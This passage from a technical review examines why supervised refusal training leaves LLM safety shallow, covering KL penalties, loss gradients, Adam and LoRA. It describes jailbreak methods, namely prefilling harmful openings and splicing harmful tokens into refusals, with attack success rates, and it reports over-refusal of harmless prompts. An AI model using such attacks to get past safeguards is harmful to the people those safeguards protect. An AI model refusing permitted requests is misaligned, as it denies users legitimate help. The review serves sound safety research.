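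*FalseReject* (2025), which presents a dataset for reducing needless refusals, includes a profile of this kind. It compares models trained on answers that reason explicitly about whether a request is safe with the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. The Qwen-2.5-7B model trained this way diverged more from the base model than the official version did, both over the first few tokens and at later positions.

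The result counts against any claim that fine-tuning on written answers can only change the opening of a response. It does not contradict Yuan and colleagues, because the training answers contained structured reasoning rather than short refusals. The measurement also used the FalseReject data, whereas Qi and colleagues used harmful answers. A model that has learned a distinctive way of answering should differ from its base model on text written that way, but this difference does not show that the model would recover from a harmful opening.

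To support the premise, we need a KL profile on harmful answers for a base model after plain SFT, along with a prefilling test like the one *Beyond Refusal Patterns* applied to base models. Profiles of finished chat models cannot replace this evidence. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* that safety training changes early positions most and later ones very little, but the models they describe were aligned by both SFT and RLHF.

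### Three methods without a reference model

The most recent comparison covers more methods but does not measure depth in tokens. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: plain SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is harmful, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and raises the odds of the preferred one. ORPO uses no reference model, so none of the three methods has a KL penalty.

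The SFT data contained 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers labelled for safety. Training for Llama and Gemma ran for three epochs, or about 470 updates, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and an effective batch size of 128.

The tests used 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 from StrongREJECT, which mixed direct requests with six kinds of attack. An automatic classifier judged whether the answers were harmful. The last column of the table below gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

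| Model and training | WildJailbreak ASR (%) | StrongREJECT ASR (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, plain SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
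| Gemma-2-9B, ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |

Plain SFT left both models easy to attack. The Llama model gave harmful answers to 65% of the role-play attacks, yet it also refused well over half of the harmless prompts. The two other methods also had no KL penalty but did much better on StrongREJECT, so omitting the penalty does not by itself determine how well a model resists attack. The comparison with ORPO needs some caution because the training data differed. ORPO's training set had only 11,179 prompts, so it can't have included all 16,000 harmless prompts used for SFT, and training on fewer harmless examples could by itself make a model refuse more attacks.

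These attacks change the prompt but don't supply the start of the answer. A model may comply with a role-play prompt because it doesn't detect that the request is harmful, regardless of how it would continue an answer that had already begun harmfully. The table therefore measures how robust the initial refusal is, and is only weak evidence of how deep the refusals are.

#### The starting checkpoints and the refusals

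Nguyen and colleagues describe all three starting points as base models, but this is doubtful for Qwen3-8B. In their appendix, they call it a reasoning model and say they turned its thinking mode on for one method and off for the others. A model that had only been pretrained would not have a thinking mode.

The test results also suggest that the Qwen model had earlier safety training. Before any fine-tuning, it gave harmful answers to 33.3% of the StrongREJECT prompts, about half the rate of the other two models. Most of those failures came from requests with shifted letters or missing vowels, where its ASR exceeded 70%. Since all seven request types had the same number of prompts, the other five must average below 19%. Its improvement to 7.4% overall after SFT is therefore poor evidence about safety training from scratch.

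A milder complication with Gemma-2-9B is that Google pretrained it by distillation from a larger model, as Nguyen and colleagues note. The distillation came before the refusal training and did not constrain it, so the refusal training objective still meets the condition for a clean case.

It is less clear who wrote the refusals. The safety data came from *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026), which proposes training models to reason about harm before refusing. Nguyen and colleagues mention that OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the dataset's reasoning, but they do not say clearly who wrote the refusals. One refusal from a model trained on the data includes the words "I'm just an AI". Few human annotators would write that, so a chat model probably wrote at least some of the text.

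#### Concentration in components

In this work, "shallow" can also mean that refusal depends on a few parts of the network. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues took 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, replaced a component's activations on the harmful prompt with those on the harmless one, and measured how much the model's preference between refusing and complying shifted.

After plain SFT, the strongest effect in Llama came from a single attention head, which worked against refusal. In Gemma, the same training gave similar effects across all the components tested. So SFT doesn't change every model's internals in the same way, even with the same data. We also can't infer how an effect is spread across tokens from how it is spread across components, since a model could use every layer to choose its first word and still have learned nothing about the tenth.

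### What supervised training changes inside the network

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) come closest to meeting all the conditions in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, though they used an artificial language. They trained a small transformer on strings generated by a formal grammar. Each input combined an operation with the material it acts on, and some combinations counted as unsafe, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" and harmful with "bomb". Safety training taught the model to answer unsafe inputs with a single null token. No chat model supplied the starting weights or wrote the refusals.

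The researchers then examined how the weights had changed. Let $W_{\text{IT}}$ be a weight matrix in one of the network's later layers before safety training, and $W_{\text{ST}}$ the same matrix afterwards. With $\Delta W = W_{\text{ST}} - W_{\text{IT}}$, the layer's response to an incoming activation $a$ is

$$W_{\text{ST}}\,a = W_{\text{IT}}\,a + \Delta W a$$

$\Delta W a$ was close to zero for safe inputs but larger for unsafe ones, where it pointed in directions that the original matrix could hardly produce. Safety training had left the original computation in place and added a small correction that responded mainly to inputs recognisable as unsafe. Successful jailbreaks produced activations resembling those of safe inputs, so they barely triggered the correction, and the model answered as it would have before the training.

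Jain and colleagues describe SFT's changes to a model's weights as minimal, although SFT has no KL term. This bears on Lee and colleagues' suggestion that DPO changes the weights so little because of its KL term. Jain and colleagues also found that SFT could usefully have changed the weights more, since adding a larger multiple of $\Delta W$ to the original weights made the SFT model more resistant to jailbreaks while preserving its performance on safe inputs.

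The experiment cannot show how deep the effect of refusal training goes, because its refusals are one token long and have no later positions. The researchers repeated parts of the analysis on real Llama models, but they used Meta's finished chat versions, which do not isolate the effect of refusal training without a KL penalty.

### Matched comparisons with penalised training

Two of these studies come close to a matched comparison between SFT and training with a penalty, both using DPO. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the DPO loss in its usual form is

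$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss has no separate KL term, but its derivation starts from the objective with the KL penalty, and $\beta$ plays the same role in both.

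Yuan and colleagues trained their SFT version of LLaMA3-8B for one more epoch with DPO, using safe answers as the preferred ones and harmful answers as the rejected ones. The ASR on CompletingAttack fell from 93.0% to 88.5%, a difference of nine questions in 200, which could well be chance. Results on the other attacks were mixed. The ASR fell from 82.0% to 62.0% on one and rose from 17.5% to 31.0% on JailbreakChat.

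Adding a stage with a penalty thus made the model at most slightly harder to attack by completion. But the model was already failing nearly every time before that stage, so a harmful effect of the penalty could have raised the failure rate only slightly. The DPO stage also used a very low learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and its reference model would ordinarily be the SFT model, which was weak against this attack.

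The synthetic experiment by Jain and colleagues is better controlled because they applied SFT, DPO and a method called unlearning to the same model. Unlearning raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, without a reference model. Both DPO and unlearning separated the activations of safe and unsafe inputs more sharply than SFT did, and both made attacks harder to construct.

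DPO, which has a KL penalty, changed the model more than SFT, which has none. This is evidence against the penalty being the main thing that prevents a substantial change. Unlearning, which also has no penalty, changed the model more than SFT too. DPO and unlearning both use rejected answers, which more likely explains their stronger effect. However, these comparisons measure how the network separates inputs, not how far into an answer the training reaches.

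### Durability

There is much less evidence that SFT refusals are easy to remove. Bianchi and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues all tested their SFT models without further fine-tuning them on harmful data. The well-known collapse in refusals after six gradient steps occurred in Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose training had included a KL penalty.

Yuan and colleagues do describe one case of removing refusals. To get a model that would write harmful answers for their training data, they fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on 330 harmful questions with answers. They started from Meta's finished chat model, so the result is again not evidence about refusals produced by SFT alone.

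The weight analysis by Jain and colleagues gives an indirect reason to expect that further training would easily undo safety training. If safety training adds a small correction and leaves the original computation intact, further training would only need to cancel the correction. A small correction could still be durable, because how quickly it disappears depends on whether the gradients from harmful examples point against it, and that has to be tested directly. A suitable test would repeat the procedure of Qi and colleagues on a base model after plain SFT, with the same hundred harmful pairs and learning rate, and record the attack success rate after each update.

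### How firm the premise is

No row in the table combines a clean training history with a direct measurement of depth.

| Study, SFT models only | Base model without reinforcement learning | Objective without KL or distillation | Author of the refusals | Evidence on depth | Evidence on durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | GPT-3.5-turbo | None, direct requests only | None |
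| Yuan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | GPT-3.5-turbo | CompletingAttack, 82.5–95.0% ASR | None |
| Jain and colleagues, synthetic model | Yes | Yes | No model, a fixed null token | None, one-token refusals | Indirect, from small weight changes |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Llama and Gemma | Yes | Yes | Probably a chat model | Indirect, from attacks on the prompt | None |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen | Doubtful | Yes | Probably a chat model | Indirect, from attacks on the prompt | None |

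Plain SFT on ordinary refusals probably does produce shallow safety without a KL penalty. Four base models from two families, trained without the penalty, learned to refuse but still completed most harmful answers that had been started for them. The main complication is that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the refusals they were trained on. This gives the KL explanation only weak support, because those refusals don't show how to continue from a harmful opening.

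This supports the behavioural version of the premise, that a model trained with SFT alone will still continue a harmful answer. The stricter version, that the model's probabilities return to those of the base model after the first few tokens, still needs evidence from a per-token KL profile of a clean case. The argument should not rely on the claim about durability until someone has tested it on such a model.

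## The case against: the loss and the data are enough

Shallow safety after plain SFT has two possible explanations that don't require a reference model. One is the training data, in which written refusals almost never follow a harmful opening. The other is the SFT loss, whose gradient is largest where the base model is least likely to produce the written refusal, usually at the first few tokens.

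### Contexts that the training data leave out

Suppose the prompt asks how to break into a house and the training answer is "I cannot help with that". SFT trains the model to predict "I" after the prompt, "cannot" after the prompt and "I", and so on. It never trains the model to predict what follows "Sure, first look for a window that", because no refusal in the data begins that way. The loss is a sum over the contexts in the data, so the model's behaviour in any other context does not affect it.

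Refusal training data omits answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which is natural because people rarely write that way, as Qi and colleagues note. As a result, a model might learn either of two rules that predict every token of the training answers equally well and so give the same loss. The first is to refuse at the start of an answer to a harmful prompt, and the second is to refuse whenever the text so far is harmful. The rules differ only after a harmful opening, where the base model's tendency to continue what it has begun favours the first.

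RLHF also gives the model little training on harmful openings, because the model rarely writes them itself. The data argument is therefore the simpler explanation, since it gives one cause for shallow safety with and without a KL penalty, whereas the KL account needs a separate cause for the SFT models.

Yuan and colleagues independently reached the same diagnosis in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, calling it refusal position bias. They counted refusal words in the answers of Meta's chat models to 800 attack queries. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct produced such a word within the first five tokens of 478 answers and after the fifth token in only 2. For the 70B version, the counts were 441 and 2. So more than 300 answers from each model began without a refusal, and almost none of them refused later. These counts are consistent with the data argument, but they don't isolate the effect of SFT because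 they come from finished chat models.

Yuan and colleagues add that an early refusal has to rely on the prompt alone, which may not show that the request is harmful. CodeAttack, one of the attacks they use, hides the harmful request inside a programming task. The harm may become obvious only once the model has written part of the answer, and ordinary refusal data contain no examples of refusing at that point.

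### Where the SFT loss has its largest gradients

The data argument is about contexts that never appear in training, while the loss argument is about why training on a whole refusal might mainly change its opening.

At each position, the model computes a logit $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

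If the next token of the written answer is $y$, the loss at that position is

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y]$$

The last term is 1 for the target token $y$ and 0 for every other token, so the gradient is the predicted distribution minus the target distribution. For the target token, the gradient has size $1 - p_y$. Gradient descent raises that token's logit in proportion to this size and lowers each of the other logits in proportion to its token's probability.

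Take a refusal whose first three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9 under the base model.

| Position in the refusal | Base model's probability | Loss (nats) | Size of the target-token gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

The gradient on the first token is ten times the gradient on the third. The first token accounts for 85% of the loss over the three tokens but only 62% of the summed gradient sizes, because the gradient on a target token cannot exceed 1. A plot of loss by position therefore exaggerates how much the training signal is concentrated on the opening.

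The first token's gradient shrinks as training raises its probability. When the probability reaches 0.95, the gradient is 0.05, below the third token's starting gradient. But the later tokens' probabilities needed to change less. Treating all other tokens as a single outcome, raising the second token from 0.5 to 0.95 takes about 0.5 nats of KL divergence, compared with 4.2 nats to raise the first from 0.01 to 0.95. A model can therefore fit the refusals almost perfectly while changing little after their openings, even without a term in the objective that pulls it back to the base model.

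In a long refusal, though, the gradient sizes of the later tokens can add up to more than that of the first. The refusal that Qi and colleagues quote from Llama-2-7B-Chat, in reply to a request about burglary, ran to 325 tokens. If each of the last 324 tokens had a probability of 0.9, their gradient sizes would add up to about 32, compared with 0.99 for the first token. Whether they outweigh the first token in practice depends on the directions of the gradients. Refusals tend to open with the same few words, so the gradients from their first tokens reinforce one another across the dataset. Later wording varies more, so much of its effect on the parameters may cancel out.

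Qi and colleagues found the largest gradients at the first few tokens while training a model on harmful answers, the reverse of refusal training. That run used the ordinary SFT loss with no KL penalty, so the concentration came from the loss and the low probability the starting model gave to a compliant opening. A direct test of the loss argument would measure the gradients at each token position while a base model learns to refuse.

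### Autoregressive consistency

Lyu and colleagues turn the loss argument into a proof. They start from what they call autoregressive consistency, a language model's tendency to continue with the kind of text already in its context. In its strict form, for any error $\epsilon > 0$ there is a position $t_c$ beyond which the base model gives the next token of the answer a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. They assume this holds for both the refusals in the safety data and the harmful answers paired with them.

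Their Lemma 1 concerns the softmax Jacobian, the matrix $A_t$ that describes how each probability at position $t$ responds to a change in each logit:

$$A_t = \operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}$$

All its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of their squares cannot exceed their sum. The sum of the eigenvalues is the trace of the matrix, which gives

$$\|A_t\|_F^2 \;\le\; \operatorname{tr}(A_t) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; 1 - p_y^2 \;<\; 1 - (1-\epsilon)^2 \;<\; 2\epsilon$$

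The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, every entry of $A_t$ is small, and small changes in the logits barely alter the probabilities.

Proposition 2.1 extends this from logits to parameters. If the derivative of the logits with respect to the parameters has a norm of at most $C$, the chain rule gives, at every late position,

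$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})\|_F < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

This proposition doesn't depend on the training objective. It also doesn't show that learning happens at early tokens in particular, because a probability near zero also responds weakly to its own logit. The derivative of $p_y$ with respect to $z_y$ is $p_y(1-p_y)$, which is about 0.01 at a probability of 0.01, 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.9. An unlikely refusal token gets a strong training signal under SFT because the loss is the negative logarithm of its probability, and differentiating the logarithm divides by that probability.

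Proposition 2.2 applies the bound to SFT and DPO. Under SFT, each late token contributes at most $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$ to the norm of the gradient. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the contributions from positions up to $t_c$ dominate. For DPO, training starts with the model equal to its reference, and the gradient of the loss for one prompt is

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\Big)$$

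Here $y^+$ is the refusal and $y^-$ the harmful answer. Both log-probabilities are sums over tokens, so the same bound limits the contribution of late tokens in each answer. The reference model does not appear in this expression, and $\beta$ only scales it, so a pull towards the reference model cannot cause the concentration, at least for the first update. The concentration comes from the base model's confidence about later tokens, which SFT and DPO share.

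Lyu and colleagues' argument applies to SFT, unlike Young's result, which depends on a harm score. They also extend the argument from one update to many, under conditions that limit how far the parameters move in total.

### When the base model is only half sure

Real text does not meet the strict assumption. Lyu and colleagues tested it on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, using the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For both refusals and harmful answers, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5, well short of certainty. They call this a "soft analogue" of the assumption and argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would serve equally well.

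At an error of 0.5, the factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ equals 1. The Frobenius norm of a softmax Jacobian is below 1 for any probabilities, so the bound in Lemma 1 no longer implies any suppression.

The logit gradient gives a tighter bound for SFT. The target token's entry has size $1-p_y$, and the other entries sum to the same amount, so the vector's norm is at most $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y)$. A late token therefore contributes at most $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon\,C$ to the parameter gradient. The table compares the two bounds in units of $C$. Any token, however unlikely, contributes at most $1.41\,C$.

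| Error $\epsilon$ | Bound of Lyu and colleagues, one late token | Tighter bound, one late token | Tighter bound, 100 late tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 71 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.014 | 1.4 |

The tighter bound supports only a weaker form of the idea. A late token with a probability of 0.5 gets about half the gradient of a very unlikely first token, so later positions can still receive a substantial gradient, especially when there are many of them. The base model would have to predict each of 100 late tokens with about 99% probability to guarantee that together they contribute no more than a single early token can.

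An average of 0.5 could also describe different texts. In one, the model gives every token a probability of about 0.5. In another, it is nearly certain of half the tokens and gives the other half almost no probability. The average target-token gradient is 0.5 in both, but in the second text almost all of it comes from the unlikely tokens, some of which may be late in the refusal.

The remark by Lyu and colleagues about equivalent wordings suggests a better version of the assumption, in which the base model has to be confident about the kind of answer but not necessarily about the exact token. A base model may be unsure whether a refusal will continue with "assist", "help" or "provide", yet almost certain that it will remain a refusal. If so, SFT can still change the wording late in the answer without teaching the model anything new about whether to refuse. The tests by Qi and colleagues support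 this version for refusals, since the base models seldom produced harmful output when forced to begin with a refusal.

The reformulation also weakens the link with the KL profile. If training made the model more likely to use "assist" than "help" late in a refusal, the divergence there would rise without changing whether the model refuses.

### A broader claim of gradient decay

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer a broader explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026 under a slightly different title. They claim that the training signal weakens at later positions in all autoregressive training, so SFT, RLHF and DPO leave those positions undertrained. If this were right, removing the KL penalty would make little difference to depth.

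They define the size of the gradient from the loss term at position $t$ as

$$\text{GradMag}(t) = \left\| \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right\|_2$$

and give two reasons why it should fall. Later tokens depend on longer contexts, which they say dilutes the gradient as it passes through the attention layers. Early tokens also influence all later predictions, so they receive gradient from many loss terms, while a late token contributes only to its own.

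Neither reason is convincing as it stands. In a transformer, every position passes through the same number of layers, and in SFT every position has its own target, so the hundredth token is no further from its loss term than the first. Early tokens do influence later predictions, but $\text{GradMag}(t)$ leaves that influence out because it measures only the gradient from the loss at position $t$. Position alone would also be an odd cause, since pretraining uses the same token-by-token loss and base models predict later tokens of an answer better than early ones. The lower SFT gradients late in a refusal are easier to explain by how well the base model already predicts the text.

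The claim about RLHF also needs a separate argument. Bach and colleagues start from the loss for predicting written text, but RLHF weights the gradients of the model's own answers by their reward, so the size of the update depends on the reward as well as on $\text{GradMag}(t)$.

The evidence comes from comparing finished models rather than from recording gradients during training. For Llama-3.1-8B on the HEx-PHI instructions, the KL divergence between the chat model and the base model fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones. Older models show the same pattern, but neither result isolates the effect of SFT.

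Bach and colleagues also counted what they call base-favoured tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. They treat these as signs of incomplete learning. In harmful contexts, they found about 45 at the first three positions and 35 from position 15 onwards, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. The count is highest at the start of the answer, where safety training has changed the model most. They attribute this to competition between the two models' preferences in early positions, but it could also arise because probabilities add up to one. Whenever training makes some tokens more likely, it must make others less likely, and those become base-favoured. A chat model identical to its base model would have none. The comparison also paired the Llama-3.1-8B base model with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from a different release, so some of the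 difference may not come from safety training.

The strongest result in the paper is an intervention on a model in use. At each step, Bach and colleagues lowered the logits of base-favoured tokens in proportion to the gap between the two models:

$$z_{\text{new}}(v) = z_{\text{chat}}(v) - \alpha\,\big(z_{\text{base}}(v) - z_{\text{chat}}(v)\big)$$

The intervention cut the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2% when the attacker supplied the first four tokens of an answer, with little loss on most tests of general ability. The base model's remaining preferences evidently help a harmful answer continue, but the experiment doesn't show why training left them in place. In the conference version, Bach and colleagues still attribute them to gradient concentration.

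### Two kinds of late position

The loss argument explains why SFT changes the model little late in a refusal. But shallow safety concerns late positions in a harmful answer, which are what a prefilling test and the KL profile of Qi and colleagues both examine. The fiftieth token of a refusal and the fiftieth token of a burglary guide can follow the same prompt, but their contexts have little else in common.

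Closeness to the base model late in a refusal is not a defect, because the base model already continues refusals well. A perfectly safe model, one that breaks off whenever an answer turns harmful, could continue its refusals exactly as the base model does. A small gradient on late refusal tokens is therefore compatible with both deep and shallow safety.

An attack by Lyu and colleagues shows that the content of the context matters more than the position. They cut off a refusal at a random point, inserted a short piece of a harmful answer and let the model continue. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it, and ten harmful tokens were often enough. The rate is probably somewhat inflated, because they counted any continuation without a standard refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens as a success. Both were finished chat models, so the experiment shows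 that the two kinds of late position differ, but not what SFT alone does to either.

How training in one context affects another is the subject of a framework by Ren and Sutherland. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing needless refusals, uses it to study how safety training spreads between prompts. After a small update on context $c$ with learning rate $\eta$, the change in another context $c'$ is approximately

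$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid c') \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(c')\, \mathcal{K}(c', c)\, \mathcal{G}(c)$$

The gradient on the logits in the training context, $\mathcal{G}(c)$, is the predicted distribution minus the target. The kernel $\mathcal{K}(c',c)$ measures how much a parameter change that alters the logits in $c$ also alters them in $c'$. $\mathcal{A}(c')$ converts the resulting logit changes into changes in log-probability.

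Let $c'$ be the prompt followed by a harmful opening. Every context in the training data contributes to the change in the model's output at $c'$. Contexts late in a refusal contribute little if their $\mathcal{G}$ is small, as in the loss argument. But the prompt alone is also a training context, and its gradient is close to 1. If the kernel between the prompt alone and $c'$ is large, training the model to begin with "I cannot" will also make "I cannot" more likely in the middle of a harmful answer. The concentration of gradients on early tokens doesn't rule this out, and it ensures that the signal that could spread is strong.

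The framework doesn't give the size of this kernel for real models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* analyzes only the first token of an answer, because each later token has its own context. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends the framework to language model fine-tuning, also notes that the extension is not straightforward.

Lyu and colleagues address harmful contexts with a separate assumption, that the base model is as confident in continuing harmful answers as in continuing refusals. If so, Lemma 1 applies there too, and even a large update changes the probabilities little. But the measured probabilities are around 0.5, where this protection fails for the same reason as before. A token's probability responds most strongly to its own logit at exactly 0.5.

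The argument is much stronger when it is about the kind of answer rather than the exact wording. After a harmful opening, the model may give half the probability to other harmful wordings and almost none to a refusal. A refusal then starts out so unlikely that even a large rise in its logit has little visible effect. Suppose that training raises the probability of refusing at the first token from 0.01 to 0.95, which adds about 7.5 to the log-odds. The table shows how likely the model would be to switch to a refusal at a given position in a harmful answer if some share of that increase carried over.

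| Share of the increase that carries over | Base model turns back with probability 1% | Base model turns back with probability 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.01% |
| A quarter | 6.2% | 0.07% |
| Half | 30% | 0.43% |
| All | 95% | 16% |

If the base model turns back from a harmful opening 1% of the time, partial carry-over from refusal training is enough to produce noticeable recovery. If it hardly ever turns back, the trained model can behave almost as before after such an opening, even though training has changed its logits substantially. This result does not depend on small gradients late in the refusals or on a KL penalty.

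The intervention by Bach and colleagues suggests that some of the effect does carry over. It amplifies the difference between the chat model and the base model, so it would have had no effect if the two models were identical after a harmful opening. It almost eliminated successful attacks, so the chat model already differed from the base model in a useful direction, but not by enough. However, the openings were only four tokens long, and the chat model's training included more than SFT. The same test on a base model trained only with SFT on refusals, with openings of different lengths, would show whether ordinary refusals have a similar effect and how far into a harmful answer it extends.

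## The reply: short, gentle training keeps the model close anyway

A defender of the KL account can accept that SFT has no KL penalty and still argue that safety stays shallow because short, gentle training keeps the model close to its starting point. This is implicit closeness, meaning that the model stays close without a penalty in the objective.

### What the loss leaves open

The best case for this reply starts from a gap in the data argument. The missing examples explain why shallow safety fits the training data, but deep safety fits it equally well, so the missing examples don't explain why training produces shallow safety.

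How the model behaves once a harmful answer has begun must depend on the starting weights and the optimiser. Training starts from a base model that usually continues such an answer, and a short run may not change the weights enough to alter that behaviour.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, also treat gentle training as a substitute for a penalty. They start from an objective that matches the model to expert answers and includes a KL penalty, and they derive the SFT loss as a special case. The reference model appears in that loss only as the term $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which doesn't depend on the weights in training and so has no effect on the updates. To replace the penalty, they cut the learning rate from the usual $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for Llama-3-8B and $10^{-6}$ for Mistral-7B. After a further stage of DPO, the length-controlled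 win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, rose from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral.

A better win rate does not show that the models stayed closer to their base models, and the experiment did not test safety. The argument also weakens the defender's case, because Wang and colleagues argue that SFT at the usual learning rate moves a model a substantial distance from its base. Yuan and colleagues trained their two smaller models at that rate, and those models remained highly vulnerable to CompletingAttack.

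### How far a short run can move a model

Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, each update subtracts $\eta$ times the gradient $g_k$ from the weights. After $K$ updates, the weights have moved by the sum of these steps. If no gradient has a norm above $G$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|\theta_K - \theta_0\| \;\le\; \eta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \|g_k\| \;\le\; \eta K G$$

A run with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and 1,000 updates is roughly the size of those by Yuan and colleagues. If the software caps the gradient norm at 1, as is common, the weights can move by at most 0.02 in total.

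To turn this into a statement about outputs, fix a context and let $\delta = \theta_K - \theta_0$. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions is zero at $\delta = 0$ and cannot be negative, so its first-order term vanishes. For small moves, the second-order term gives

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} F\, \delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_{\theta_0}}\!\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_t)^{\top}\right]$$

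where $\pi_{\theta_0}(y_t)$ is the starting model's probability for the next token in that context. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information. It measures how strongly the model's log-probabilities respond to a change in each direction of weight space. If $f$ is its largest eigenvalue, the divergence is at most about $\tfrac{1}{2} f (\eta K G)^2$. Halving the number of updates cuts this ceiling to a quarter.

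The weight bound limits behaviour in every context, whereas a KL penalty hardly affects what follows a harmful opening. Implicit closeness could therefore restrain a model more than the explicit penalty does in the contexts that a prefilling test examines. That helps the defender, but it also means that the two mechanisms are not interchangeable in those contexts, which are the ones that matter most.

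### Adam and low-rank adapters

Most developers fine-tune with Adam or its variant AdamW, and the bound for plain gradient descent does not carry over. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, $m$, and of its square, $v$, and updates the weight by

$$\Delta \theta_i = -\eta\, \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient keeps its sign and size, the ratio is close to 1, so the weight moves by about $\eta$ at each update, however small the gradient is. After 1,000 updates at $2 \times 10^{-5}$, a single weight can have moved by about 0.02. For a model with seven billion weights, the whole vector can have moved by about $0.02 \times \sqrt{7 \times 10^9} \approx 1{,}700$. If a typical weight has a size of 0.02, that is as large as the entire weight vector.

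In real runs, the weights move much less because successive updates partly cancel. If the signs of the updates were random, a typical weight would move by about 0.0006 and the whole weight vector by about 53, or 3% of its length. But if closeness depends on this cancellation, it has to be measured in each run, because the learning rate and the number of steps don't guarantee it.

The Adam optimizer also complicates the argument from small gradients. A weight that affects only the late tokens of a refusal may get a tiny gradient and still move about as fast as one that affects the first token. Most weights in a transformer affect all token positions, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

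LoRA adds the low-rank product of two trained matrices, $B$ and $A$, to each frozen matrix $W_0$:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ is zero at the start of training, so $W$ initially equals $W_0$. The small inner dimension limits the directions in which $W$ can change, but not how far it can move. Developers also often use higher learning rates with LoRA, as Yuan and colleagues did.

Weight decay shrinks the trained weights a little at each step. In full fine-tuning, this pulls the weights towards zero, which doesn't help keep them near the base model. With LoRA, it shrinks $B$ and $A$, which pulls $W$ back towards $W_0$. An SFT run with LoRA and weight decay therefore has a penalty on distance from the starting weights, though not a KL penalty.

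### Early stopping as a penalty on distance

The idea that stopping training early works like a penalty is older than language models. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, trace it to applied mathematics in 1974 and to neural networks in 1989. They compare two ways of fitting a linear model: gradient descent with infinitely small steps, stopped at time $t$, and ridge regression, which adds $\lambda$ times the squared length of the weight vector to the squared error. Because training starts at zero, that length is also the distance from the start. Shifting the origin gives the same result for any other starting point.

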